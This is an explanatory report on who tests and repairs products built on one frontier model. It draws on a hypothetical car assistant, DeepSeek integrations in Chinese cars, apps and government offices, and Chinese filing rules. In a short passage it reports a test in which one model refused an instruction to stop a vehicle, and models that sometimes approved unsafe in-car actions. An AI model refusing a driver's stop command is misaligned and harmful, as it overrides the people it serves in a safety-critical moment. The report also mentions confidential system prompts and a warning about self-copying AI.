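# Safety obligations when one frontier AI model is built into thousands of products

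## How a model becomes part of a product, and who controls each layer

A large language model is a computer program that, after training on a very large body of text, continues whatever text it receives. The most capable ones, often called frontier models, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. As a result, few organisations make frontier models, and many others build on them. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have put features based on OpenAI's ChatGPT into their cars' voice assistants (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, *From Intent to Action*, 2026). In 2025, many Chinese companies and public bodies rushed to build in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The upstream developer is the organisation that trains a model and releases or hosts it. The integrator, which legal texts often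 call the "downstream provider", is the organisation that builds the model into its own product or service.

Safety obligations are duties to find, disclose and fix the ways a product can hurt someone. They are hard to allocate because the product is much more than the model. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) count the prompts, document search, memory, connections to other software, monitoring and human operators as part of the system. The product's integrated behaviour is what this whole system does, and it can be better or worse than the bare model's behaviour.

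### One request in an imagined car

A driver on a motorway notices an orange symbol on the dashboard and says: "What's that lane light? Can you switch it off?"

Speech recognition software turns the sound into text. In this car it comes from a specialist supplier that the carmaker chose, and those two companies can change it. If it hears "main light", the language model receives a perfectly good question about headlights, with no sign that anything went wrong. The model's developer cannot detect the mistake from the text alone. The driver might. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, spoke their test commands aloud for this reason: they wanted to strain transcription, model and vehicle command together. (One of the four works at Jaguar Land Rover.)

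The car's software then puts a system prompt in front of the driver's words. The integrator writes this set of instructions once, in ordinary language, and the software sends it with every request. It tells the model that it is the assistant in this make of car, that it should answer in two sentences, and that it should not give legal advice. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system prompt that asks for healthy recipes. When the user asks what to cook, the model suggests a healthy dish, although the user never mentioned health.

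The upstream developer may have instructions that rank above the carmaker's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the ranking of OpenAI's, developers' and users' instructions a chain of command. The model learns this ranking in training, and no separate software enforces it. Neumann and colleagues cite research in which models struggle to follow complex constraints, particularly in long dialogues. They also write that each party normally sees only the instructions it added, and that the driver sees none of them. Asking the assistant is not a reliable way to find out, because some system prompts include an instruction to keep the rules confidential.

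The assistant needs the owner's manual to explain the light. A retrieval layer searches a store of documents and adds to the model's input the passages that seem to match, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The carmaker's technical writers wrote the manual, and its software team decided how to search it. If the search returns a page for last year's car, where the same symbol meant something else, the reply will be fluent but wrong, and only someone who kept a record of the retrieved passages can find out why. An integrator such as the carmaker can also have its model supplier run part of this layer. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company opened its own web search, file reading and link reading to outside developers in November 2026, with its service assembling the material for the model.

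All of this reaches the model as one long text. The carmaker has the least control over the model itself. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with older practice in safety-critical engineering, where a manufacturer could demand evidence about a machine-learning component from data collection through to testing. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model has had no say in its data or training. It can see that an answer is bad and rewrite the text around the model, but it has little means of finding the cause inside the model.

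The model cannot operate the car directly, but it can produce a tool call, which is a structured message, such as "set lane assist to off", in a format that the carmaker's engineers defined. Vehicle software reads the message and either carries it out or rejects it. An assistant can have many such tools. *TRACE* (2026) describes CAR-bench, a research test for in-car assistants that has 58 interlinked tools and 19 policies the assistant must obey.

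Afroze and colleagues explain why understanding the words is not enough at this step. Whether to unlock the doors depends on whether the car is parked or at highway speed, on who is speaking, on whether the car has authenticated that person, and on whether the assistant has access to the locks at all. They sort the possible decisions into seven:

- execute the command
- refuse
- ask for clarification
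- ask for confirmation
- leave the action to the driver's own controls
- start an emergency response
- make no tool call, because the function is missing

One proposed scheme for AI models in cars leaves a request to turn off lane assist at highway speed to the driver's own controls. It also calls for a separate enforcement layer that checks permissions and vehicle state before the car acts, because even the strongest models tested occasionally approved an action when they should have responded differently. The carmaker writes that layer and can change it. The supplier of a hosted model sees the message the model sends, but learns what the car did only if the car's software reports back.

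An output filter may check the draft reply and block it before the driver hears anything. Products differ in whether they have a filter and who supplies it. In DeepSeek's own app, safety checks work together with the model. Developers who call the model from their own products can have inputs and outputs checked by enabling a parameter, and DeepSeek tells those who serve the public to enable it. A filter that examines only the wording of replies would let "Lane assist is now off" through.

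Finally, a synthetic voice reads out the reply, which may come too late to be useful. Feakins and colleagues got output from some models in under a tenth of a second but waited many seconds for others. The driver is the only person present when the whole chain fails, and cannot tell from the one sentence they hear whether the recogniser, the manual, the model or the carmaker's instructions were at fault.

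### Three ways to integrate

How much the upstream developer can still do about any of this depends on where the model runs and whose copy it is.

A carmaker can call a hosted model, which runs on its supplier's servers and answers requests through a programming interface (API). It can also download open weights, the numerical parameters that a developer has published for anyone to run and alter, and run them unchanged on its own machines. Or it can use a derivative, a new model made from an existing one. Fine-tuning continues the training on extra examples, such as a carmaker's service dialogues. Merging combines the parameters of several models. Distillation trains a second model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of the first. Compression stores the parameters less precisely, so that the model might fit on a computer in the car and work without an internet connection.

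| Route | What the upstream developer can observe | What it can correct | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Text that passes through its servers, as far as contract and law allow; not the vehicle or the rest of the product | The model and its own filters, for every product that calls the corrected version | Access: it can retire a version or close an account |
| Open weights, unchanged | Nothing, unless integrators or users report it | Only its next release, which each integrator may install or ignore | Its own download page; existing copies keep working |
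| Derivative that others run | Nothing by default; it may not know that the derivative exists | The original model; someone else has to rebuild the derivative | The original's download page; the derivative stays in use |

In the hosted row, the developer has a good deal of power, and DeepSeek's change log shows that the company uses it regularly. On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek put a new model behind the name "deepseek-flash", and products that called that name got the new model with no change to their own code. In September it had retired an older model and temporarily routed requests for the old name to the successor. Switching models this way can deliver a correction to every customer in a day, but it can also change a product without any action by the integrator. Some suppliers instead offer a pinned version, a fixed model that the product keeps calling until someone edits the code, so a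 correction reaches the product only after that edit.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer update or withdraw the model for every user. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hosts can roll out a fix to everyone, but developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone adopts an update, and nobody can recall weights after release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, acknowledges that OpenAI can neither add new safeguards nor revoke access if attackers remove the existing ones.

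Two common arrangements don't fit neatly into the table. A cloud company may host another developer's open weights, in which case the cloud company, not the developer, sees the traffic and can swap the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can still act on the fine-tuned version.

Modifying a model can also raise its risk without anyone intending it. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), those who modify a model may know too little about the original to judge what their change has done, and the original's developer cannot foresee every change that others will make.

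### Why a test of the model is not a test of the product

OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other organisations would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. It warned that some of those organisations would need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

A test of the bare model leaves out the carmaker's prompt, the manual and the car. Such tests are useful because if a model has a dangerous ability or is easy to manipulate, every product built on it starts out with the same problem, and it makes sense to look for that problem once, in the model itself. But they can't show whether lane assist switches off at 120 kilometres an hour. That depends on whether the model receives the car's speed, which commands the carmaker lets it use, and what the vehicle software blocks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe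 that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

The added layers can also turn a useful trait into a fault. Developers deliberately train models to refuse some instructions, and in a chatbot an unnecessary refusal is mostly an annoyance. In the bench tests by Feakins and colleagues, however, one model refused an instruction to stop the vehicle.

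Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that testing only the finished product is also insufficient, because such tests may show that something went wrong without revealing which combination of parts caused it. They give the example of a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The retrieval layer adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classification service labels the case a crisis, the model writes a reply to a person in crisis, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. This can happen without any component being broken. Neumann and Singh draw on a survey of auditing research, not measurements of live products, so how often such chains occur remains an open question. Whoever has to repair the chatbot still needs to know which part to change, and typically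 no single organisation can see all the parts.

Product tests go out of date when the underlying model changes. If a carmaker finished testing an assistant built on "deepseek-flash" on 16 October 2026, its results were for a different version from the one running the next day.

### Testing, informing and repairing

In the terms of service for its developer platform, DeepSeek describes what it supplies as neutral, basic technology that forms only part of downstream systems, and it makes the integrator responsible for those systems. That responsibility covers several jobs with different requirements.

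Testing requires access to the system being tested, so the carmaker is the obvious candidate to test the assistant as a whole. The developer has to tell the carmaker about the model's weaknesses and coming changes, and the carmaker has to tell the developer what happens on the road, because neither can find these things out alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, in its account of the European Union's AI Act, that companies building on a general-purpose model depend on upstream assurances about its behaviour. A contract that makes these companies responsible does not supply those assurances. To repair a fault, an organisation needs control of the faulty layer and a way to get the change into products people already use. An over-the-air update, for example, sends new software to a car through its network connection.

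An organisation can do one of these jobs without doing the others. Suppose the carmaker's test drivers discover that the model sends the lane-assist command whenever someone says "switch it off". The carmaker can quickly protect its own customers by having the vehicle software reject the command while the car is moving, but this does not change the model. Other companies that use the same model keep the fault until they find it themselves, or until the carmaker tells the developer, the developer corrects the model and the corrected version reaches them. If the developer does not announce the correction, integrators that had built workarounds will not know to test again.

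Any product of this kind raises three questions. Who tests the finished product, rather than the model inside it? How do the instructions, documents and controls that integrators add change the product's risk? And how does a fix by the upstream developer reach products that thousands of other organisations run?

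## The 2025 wave of integrations in China

DeepSeek released two models within a month of each other, and press accounts of what followed sometimes confuse them. DeepSeek (2024) announced V3, a general-purpose chat model with 671 billion parameters, on 26 December 2024. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. The rush of integrations followed R1, but Li (2025), in the state-run China Daily article *Carmakers signing up to use DeepSeek AI*, places the carmaker Geely's announcement of 6 February two weeks after the release of V3. V3 had been out for six weeks by then, and R1 for 17 days.

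The most widely repeated counts come from *China embeds DeepSeek AI in everything from cars to police work*, which the technology news site Rest of World published in mid-March 2025. More than 20 Chinese car brands had announced plans to embed DeepSeek's models, nearly 100 hospitals had announced they would adopt them, and the five largest smartphone sellers in China had added DeepSeek in system updates. Rest of World took the car figure from local news reports. The car and hospital figures are counts of announcements, and some of the products did not exist yet.

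### Cars

According to Monika, in *Geely announces deep integration of in-house developed Xingrui, DeepSeek R1*, Geely planned to distil R1's abilities into two models of its own rather than put R1 itself in charge of its cars. One model would operate vehicle functions and the other would start interactions with the driver. Geely said the resulting system would understand vague requests and use about 2,000 onboard interfaces. By comparison, the CAR-bench research test has 58 tools. Because Geely's models would be derivatives, an improvement to R1 would reach its drivers only if Geely repeated the training.

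A day later, Voyah, Dongfeng Motor's premium brand, said that it had embedded DeepSeek, first in two production car models, and that distillation and training were starting that same Friday. It's hard to see how both can be true of a finished product. Perhaps the first version called an existing DeepSeek model while Voyah trained its own, but Li does not explain.

BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, joined on 10 February, but reports differ on which part of the car was involved. Fortune (2025) wrote that BYD was integrating DeepSeek's models into its intelligent driving software. Asia Business Daily's *"Also Used by BYD"... The 'Deepseek Craze' Sweeping China* mentioned BYD's vehicles in general and said that carmakers expected better voice commands. This uncertainty matters because a model that answers questions in the cabin needs very different tests from one that helps to steer.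 Two days before BYD's announcement, CarNewsChina's *Chinese automakers are accelerating DeepSeek AI model adoption to power smart cars* (2025) listed mostly conversational functions: understanding commands, following several turns of dialogue, and guessing what the driver wants.

Some cars use more than one AI model. SAIC Volkswagen's Teramont Pro, which the company introduced on 17 February, combines DeepSeek with ERNIE Bot, from the search company Baidu, according to S&P Global's *SAIC Volkswagen integrates DeepSeek AI model into smart cockpit* (2025). DeepSeek supplies the "in-depth thinking" and ERNIE Bot the comprehension. If the assistant gives a bad answer, the carmaker has to examine both models and whatever software divides the work between them.

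BMW's chief executive, Oliver Zipse, announced at the Shanghai auto show on 23 April that the company would add DeepSeek to new cars in China from later that year, Reuters (2025) reported. The 5 Series, the i5 and the X3 would get it first, and BMW also promised it to existing owners whose cars ran the same operating system, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek available in BMW models from Q3* (2025). Zipse said the model would give the existing assistant access to information well beyond the vehicle. For questions about the car itself, BMW worked with Alibaba to develop Car Genius, an agent that would serve as a digital manual in the Neue Klasse models due in 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese tech to aid global smart cars* (2025).

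Press totals vary, partly because journalists counted different things. On 12 February, TMTPost's *DeepSeek AI Model Gains Traction in Automotive Industry* (2025) reported more than ten car brands. It listed Zeekr separately from Geely, which controls it, and Voyah separately from Dongfeng, which owns it. The same day, CNBC reported more than eight car companies, according to Asia Business Daily. Five days later, Li reported that more than a dozen makers had integrated DeepSeek and that at least 20 had either integrated it or planned to. Ren, in *How DeepSeek's AI has become a must-have feature in Chinese smart EVs*, counted about two dozen with plans. None of these reports supports the claim that more than 20 carmakers use DeepSeek.

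### Phones, messaging and search

Tencent's test may have made DeepSeek available to more people than all the cars combined. On 16 February the company announced that selected users of Weixin, the mainland Chinese version of WeChat, could use R1 for free in the app's search function. According to Xinhua's *Multiple sectors adopt DeepSeek integration to harness AI empowerment* (2025), the model drew on material retrieved from Weixin's public accounts and other web pages. Weixin has more than a billion monthly users, but Tencent did not say how many it had selected. According to an AFP report in Fortune, Tencent said the next day that selected users of its chatbot, Yuanbao, could send a question either to DeepSeek or to Tencent's own reasoning model.

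Neither report names the integration route, but Tencent probably ran the open weights on its own machines. Users of DeepSeek's app had been getting "server busy" messages since the Lunar New Year, and internet companies saw that they could win those users by offering R1 with enough computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Who Can Harness DeepSeek's Massive Traffic* (2025). The cloud divisions of Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu were also offering DeepSeek's models to customers. A business could therefore build on DeepSeek's models without dealing with the company itself, and rely on its cloud provider for updates.

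On the same day as Tencent's announcement, Baidu said it would connect DeepSeek to its search engine and to AgentBuilder, a platform on which outside developers make and tune their own assistants. An assistant built on that platform with DeepSeek involves at least three organisations: DeepSeek, Baidu and the developer.

Less is known about phones. Honor was among the companies that had begun integrating DeepSeek by 12 February, and a month later Rest of World's count included all five of the largest phone sellers. A system update can put a new assistant on phones that people already own. But the count doesn't show how the assistant reached phones or what it was allowed to do, such as whether it could only chat or could also send messages and open other apps.

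### Government offices, hospitals and air conditioners

Shenzhen was the first Chinese city to announce its use of DeepSeek in government services, according to Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025), an article on the city government's website. In early February, its Longgang district connected R1 to the district's computer systems, which serve more than 20,000 civil servants. Longgang also added a DeepSeek assistant for businesses to a WeChat mini-program. On 18 February, Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees", software assistants with access to local document collections. The district uses them in 240 kinds of administrative work, including document processing, public services, emergency management and attracting investment. Asia Times reported that the city governments of Guangzhou, Nanjing, Suzhou, Zhengzhou and Hohhot said their computing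 networks were connected to R1.

Futian's results are among the few performance figures from the wave. The assistants formatted documents correctly 95% of the time and cut review time by 90%. Accuracy in handling requests from the public rose from 70% to 95%. Shenzhen Daily does not report who measured this, on how many cases, or what counted as accurate. A correctly formatted document can also have the wrong contents. If the 95% accuracy figure is right, one public request in 20 still went wrong, which may be acceptable for a question about opening hours but is less acceptable in emergency management.

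Most of these jobs amount to searching, drafting and sorting, with a civil servant who can check the result. Officials in Linyi, a city in Shandong province, brought DeepSeek closer to lending decisions by adding it to their digital government system, which includes a service that compiles credit profiles of businesses. The service had profiled more than 14,000 firms and helped with the approval of loans worth 3.66 billion yuan (about $510 million), but it isn't clear how much DeepSeek contributed to any profile. Wu Shenkuo of the Internet Society of China warned in the same article against over-reliance and systemic risks, and called for a careful assessment of fairness in government decisions made with AI. National guidelines for government use did not come until October 2025.

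The hospital announcements often described plans. South China Hospital in Shenzhen, for example, was building a system for clinical care, research and management. It hoped that AI agents would one day act as "digital avatars" for its doctors and nurses. Midea, China's biggest home appliance company, launched air conditioners with DeepSeek.

### Why it went so fast

Companies didn't need to ask DeepSeek for permission to build its models into their products. V3's licence already allowed them to modify the model and use it commercially, though it prohibited military applications and fully automated legal services, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek V3 emerges as China's most powerful open-source language model to date*. With R1, DeepSeek switched to the MIT License, a standard licence that lets people do almost anything with the material. DeepSeek explicitly invited companies to distil and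 commercialise R1, as Geely set out to do. It also released six smaller models distilled from R1, which need much less computing power and so are easier for companies to run on their own hardware. The MIT License does not require anyone to test a product, report a fault or install a later version.

R1 was also cheap. Companies that preferred the hosted model paid $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 per million tokens of output. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At those prices, a request with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, including the reasoning, cost about a third of a US cent. In *China's DeepSeek Triggers Cycle Of Disruption* (2025), S&P Global Ratings expected the model to be a boon for the many Chinese firms that could not get the most advanced chips.

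Competition and investor interest also gave companies a good reason to announce integrations early, whether or not the product was ready. Chinese car buyers increasingly choose cars for their digital features, and industry insiders told Ren that DeepSeek had become a source of national pride that would help to sell cars. BYD's shares rose by more than 4.5% in Hong Kong on 11 February, the day after its announcement. Dao Insights' *BYD, Geely, Cadillac?* reports that many commentators credited DeepSeek, although BYD had presented its wider driver-assistance plans at the same event. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, two listed firms that investors had picked as likely winners felt obliged to say that their business outlook had not changed.

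Official encouragement helped, but it probably did not start the wave. President Xi Jinping met business leaders, including DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, on 17 February, and the People's Daily presented DeepSeek's attendance as a sign that the central government valued innovation. Geely, Voyah, BYD, Tencent and Baidu had already announced their integrations by then. But Premier Li Qiang had met Liang on 20 January, the day R1 was released, and companies may have taken that as an earlier signal. Techdirt's *DeepSeek Is Already Being Applied Widely Across China's Industries* quotes a broader explanation from Rest of World, in which Tilly Zhang, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, says that government, companies and investors all believe China's opportunity in AI lies more in applications.

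### Testing before launch

None of these announcements, as the press reported them, describes a safety test of the finished product. Tencent's comes closest. Xinhua's English report calls the Weixin trial a "gray-box test", but the original Chinese term most likely means a gradual release, in which a company turns on a feature for some users, watches for problems and then extends it. AFP called it a beta test. This is a sensible way to launch a search feature and limits how many people encounter a fault, but the first to encounter it are ordinary users.

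The speed of these integrations limited how much testing could have been done. Futian introduced its 70 assistants 29 days after DeepSeek released R1, with the Lunar New Year holiday in between, and Longgang finished its integration even sooner. In that time a team can check that answers look reasonable and that documents are formatted correctly. It would struggle to test 240 kinds of administrative task thoroughly unless it had already built and tested most of the system around another model. Some integrators had done so, such as Chinese carmakers, which were working on voice assistants long before DeepSeek existed.

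Companies may have tested these integrations without publishing the results, since product announcements seldom include test reports. China also requires a filing for public generative AI services, which involves an assessment before launch. Applications that directly call an already filed model need only a lighter registration. BMW's deployment was still months away when Zipse announced it, which left time for testing.

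The risk is hard to judge because "integrated DeepSeek" can describe very different products. It can mean the full R1 on a cloud company's servers, one of the six small distilled models on a local machine, or a carmaker's own model trained on R1's answers. The announcements rarely identify the exact version, and they don't include the system prompt, the filters, the rules for when a car may refuse a command, or the number of people who keep using the feature. Organisations that run the weights privately also have to secure their servers, and some left theirs open to the internet.

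### Doubao and the carmakers' own models in 2026

By 2026 one of the most widely used AI models in Chinese cars was Doubao, from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. Gasgoo's *Why are major AI companies racing to partner with automakers?* (2026) reports that BYD has built Doubao into the cockpit system of every car model on sale in five of its brands and series. Sixteen months earlier, BYD had announced that it was integrating DeepSeek. It is unclear whether Doubao replaced DeepSeek in those cars or runs alongside it, so even the February 2025 list of companies is an unreliable guide to which AI models their cars use now.

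Tesla's cars in China use both ByteDance's Doubao and DeepSeek. In July 2026, Tesla began sending software version 2026.14.13 to new and some existing Model 3, Y, S and X cars in China. The update adds Doubao as a separate app for conversation, storytelling, English practice and debate. According to TechNode's *Tesla China rolls out Doubao-powered voice assistant to four vehicle lines* (2026), the voice assistant also sends Doubao commands for navigation, media and air conditioning, along with questions about the owner's manual, while DeepSeek handles broader conversation. Presumably, Doubao would answer a driver's question about a warning light, and DeepSeek would answer one about history. If either supplier changes its model, Tesla has to know which part of the assistant is affected and test it again.

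In April 2025, Mercedes-Benz showed a long-wheelbase CLA that used Doubao for tasks such as finding restaurants. The company expanded the partnership that September, according to Xinhua's *Tesla integrates Chinese Doubao AI model for in-vehicle systems* (2026). The assistant in its electric CLA and GLC now understands vague commands and converses in dialect.

SAIC's Roewe brand lets the model operate more of the car. In the Roewe M7, Doubao connects to more than 300 vehicle control functions. The Jiayue 07, which opened for pre-orders in September 2026, goes further. Gasgoo's *"Doubao Automotive" Arrives, Debuts in Roewe Jiayue 07* (2026) reports that its design ties the assistant into vehicle control, navigation and intelligent driving, and gives AI direct control over the car's hardware. That reads like publicity, and "direct" may well be an exaggeration, since the article does not describe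 what checks the model's commands before they reach the hardware. A safety assessor would want to see those checks first. The driver-assistance system, at least, uses a separate chip and a model from another company, Momenta.

Other carmakers keep more of the work in-house. Li Auto and XPENG have developed their own vision-language-action models for assisted driving, which take in camera images and language and produce driving actions. For assisted driving, the upstream developer and the integrator are therefore the same company, which can trace a fault on the road back to the training data. Geely is an intermediate case because it has its own model but trained it using another developer's model.

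### A map of who supplies whom

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collected and counted press reports of deals across the whole AI industry. It started from 36 model developers, including DeepSeek, and used Google searches to find each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model read more than 13,000 of the documents found and recorded every relationship in which one organisation supplied, funded, owned or regulated another. This produced a list of about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that came up fewer than three times. In a manual check of 50 relationships, 45 matched the source on every point, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four could not be checked.

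Among established ties between companies, the best-connected 10% of companies account for 80% of the links, and in the part of the network that concerns AI models the figure is 85%. Cen and colleagues also calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's share of the links. One divided by that index gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration. For AI models that number is about 28, although 1,204 companies appear in that part of the network. If one of the best-connected companies withdraws a model or ships a faulty one, many others could have a problem at the same time.

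Some of this concentration comes from the method. Every search began with one of the 36 developers, so the documents were likely to show those developers at the centre. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that this skews their rankings. The evidence for their conclusion that concentration is rising is mixed. The share held by the top 10% and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, have both risen since 2023. But the number of equally connected companies has also risen, which on its own would suggest that the network is becoming less concentrated.

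The map covers the Chinese wave thinly. Its searches were in English, from a San Francisco location, with extra searches of three English-language business and technology sites. It shows 67 supply links for DeepSeek, which ranks fourteenth by that measure, but Rest of World's count of Chinese hospitals alone is higher. Links also aren't weighted by use, so a carmaker with a million cars on the road can count as much as a start-up that has only issued a press release.

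The map links organisations but does not record which version of a model runs in which product, so DeepSeek could not use it as a recall list. The map also omits private deals. Open weights add to these omissions, because a district office can download R1 without signing a contract or telling anyone.

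## What Chinese rules require of products built on a filed model

A company can build R1 into a product without telling DeepSeek. But if the Chinese public will use the product, the company usually has to tell the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, or one of its local offices. This duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023 and are binding. Most of the detail on testing and updates is in standards and official guides, which have less legal force.

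### Who counts as a provider

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including from abroad. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) concluded that a company can count as a provider even if it only calls another company's model through an API or wraps an existing AI product in its own interface. DeepSeek and a carmaker that uses its model can therefore both be providers, each for its own service.

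The Measures don't define "the public", so it is unclear whether they cover some products. In Han Kun's view, they may cover a supplier that sells only to businesses if those businesses offer the product to the public, for example as a customer service chatbot. They may also cover a trial version once enough people are testing it. Tencent's trial of R1 in Weixin could well have been covered, depending on how many users the company selected.

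The Measures do not apply to purely internal use. They did not cover the part of Longgang district's system that gave its civil servants access to R1, and they do not cover a hospital's "all-in-one machine", a server that comes with a model already installed, if only its doctors use it. Some organisations keep their own register for such cases. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for AI projects on campus, records who can use the system, how many people will, which base model it uses and whether that model has a filing number. The university could then at least find the projects that depend on a faulty model.

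Even a public service needs a safety assessment and a filing only if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The register includes much besides the news sites and social networks this phrase seems to describe. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) lists registrations from May and June 2026 that include customer service software from the ride-hailing company Didi, a model from the appliance maker Gree and the NetEase Youdao dictionary. Either local regulators read the phrase broadly or companies register as a precaution, since app stores may ask for the paperwork. An assistant that summarises patient records for doctors needs no entry, although its mistakes could do far more harm than a dictionary's.

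### Filing and registration

A public product that needs an entry goes through either a filing or the lighter registration. Sabio writes for AppInChina, a company that sells help with both, so the advice may be overcautious. Sabio sorts products roughly as follows.

| Product | Likely procedure | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Public product that calls a filed model and leaves it unchanged | Registration | Mainly the local internet office |
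| Public product that runs open weights on the integrator's own machines | Filing | The provincial office, then the CAC |
| Public product built on a fine-tuned, merged or distilled model | Filing | The provincial office, then the CAC |
| Tool for an organisation's own staff | None | Nobody |

The second row matters because DeepSeek's weights are free to download. A company that calls R1 through a cloud provider's filed service can probably register, but one that runs the same weights on its own machines probably has to file, even though its users might notice no difference. Geely's use of distilled models also suggests that it would have to file.

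According to Sabio, an integrator can usually write prompts, design workflows and build its own interface and still use the registration route. It is less clear whether a product that adds retrieval can use that route, because a knowledge base can change what the product tells people. Sabio advises companies to ask their local office first.

The Guangzhou city government has published an undated guide for companies, the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, which describes the process in six steps:

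1. The company contacts the provincial internet office and gets the form.
2. It prepares the documents.
3. It carries out an internal assessment and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the product fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
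6. The national regulator reviews the documents and the technology again, and issues a number if it is satisfied.

The guide gives these steps for both procedures. But the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest of its regular notices on the register, says that local offices carry out registration, so the sixth step probably applies only to filings.

Both kinds of applicant describe how their product works and how they moderate its content. They submit the user agreement, the privacy policy, the list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. They also provide two kinds of test account, one with the moderation the company has added and one without it. Only a company that is filing must also submit a safety assessment report.

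An official can use those two accounts to ask the product the same forbidden question twice. If the product blocks the question on the account with added moderation but gives a harmful answer on the other, its safety depends on the added filter. If it gives the harmful answer on both, the filter isn't working. Few procedures anywhere give a regulator such an easy way to test one added layer directly.

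In Guangzhou, the integrator assesses the product before launch and officials test it again. But without a report, the integrator doesn't have to set out its results in one place. *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), required the report for a filing to give a result for each requirement, with evidence. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part all had to sign.

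Other local offices may not follow Guangzhou's practice. According to Sabio, China has no uniform national checklist for registration, and local offices decide which documents they want. Sabio says a typical application may include both safety test questions and the results. Guangzhou's list does not mention results, so an integrator in another province might have to show more of its testing.

Filing in Beijing took two months on average by February 2026, after the city had introduced individual guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). For a registration, Sabio recommends allowing several weeks to several months. A company that offered R1 to the public in February 2025, within weeks of the model's release, would have struggled to complete a new filing first. It could have relied on a filing that it or its cloud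 provider already had, or launched before a new filing was complete.

### What the safety assessment measures

The current test methods are in *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), a standard that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration issued in April 2025 and that took effect that November. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft it. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, is only recommended, but regulators use it to support filings, so applicants have good reason to follow it. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard from a research centre at Georgetown University, includes an editor's warning that fierce competition and rapid model releases make it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are.

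The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, eight kinds of discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of privacy. A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them. People then check the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software such as a keyword list or a classifier checks at least 1,000. A model passes each check if at least 90% of the answers are free of the listed risks.

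Providers also test refusals, using at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and another 300 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer might otherwise block altogether.

For an integrator, the most important detail is a short note in the standard that defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any further processing. The 90% pass rate therefore applies to the model's output before any filter has removed anything. The standard does not specify whether the integrator's system prompt and retrieved documents should be in place during the test.

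Other parts of the standard do concern the finished service. Providers have to screen what users type, employ enough people to monitor the service, and accept complaints. The assessor checks most of this by reading documents, looking at settings and interviewing staff. One of the few tests that involve typing questions into the live service covers intellectual property.

The standard covers accuracy in much less detail than forbidden content. Providers should take technical measures to reduce errors, but the assessor only checks that the technical plan includes them, and there is no minimum accuracy score. For sensitive uses such as automatic control and medical information, providers should also add protection suited to the risk, which the assessor again checks only in the plan. A car assistant could therefore meet every numerical threshold and still explain the wrong dashboard symbol or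 switch off lane assist at the wrong moment, because neither error involves forbidden content.

The 2025 standard also drops two passages from the committee's 2024 document, on which it builds. The first required anyone who built a service on a third party's base model to use a filed one. Registration still depends on a filed model, but the standard no longer requires a company that files its own derivative to start from a filed base model. In the second passage, the committee told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI help with malware and with biological or chemical weapons.

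### When the underlying model changes

The 2025 standard requires a provider to carry out another safety assessment after every "important" update, but doesn't define "important". It leaves the assessment to the provider and doesn't require a new filing. An assessor should find a record of an assessment for each such update.

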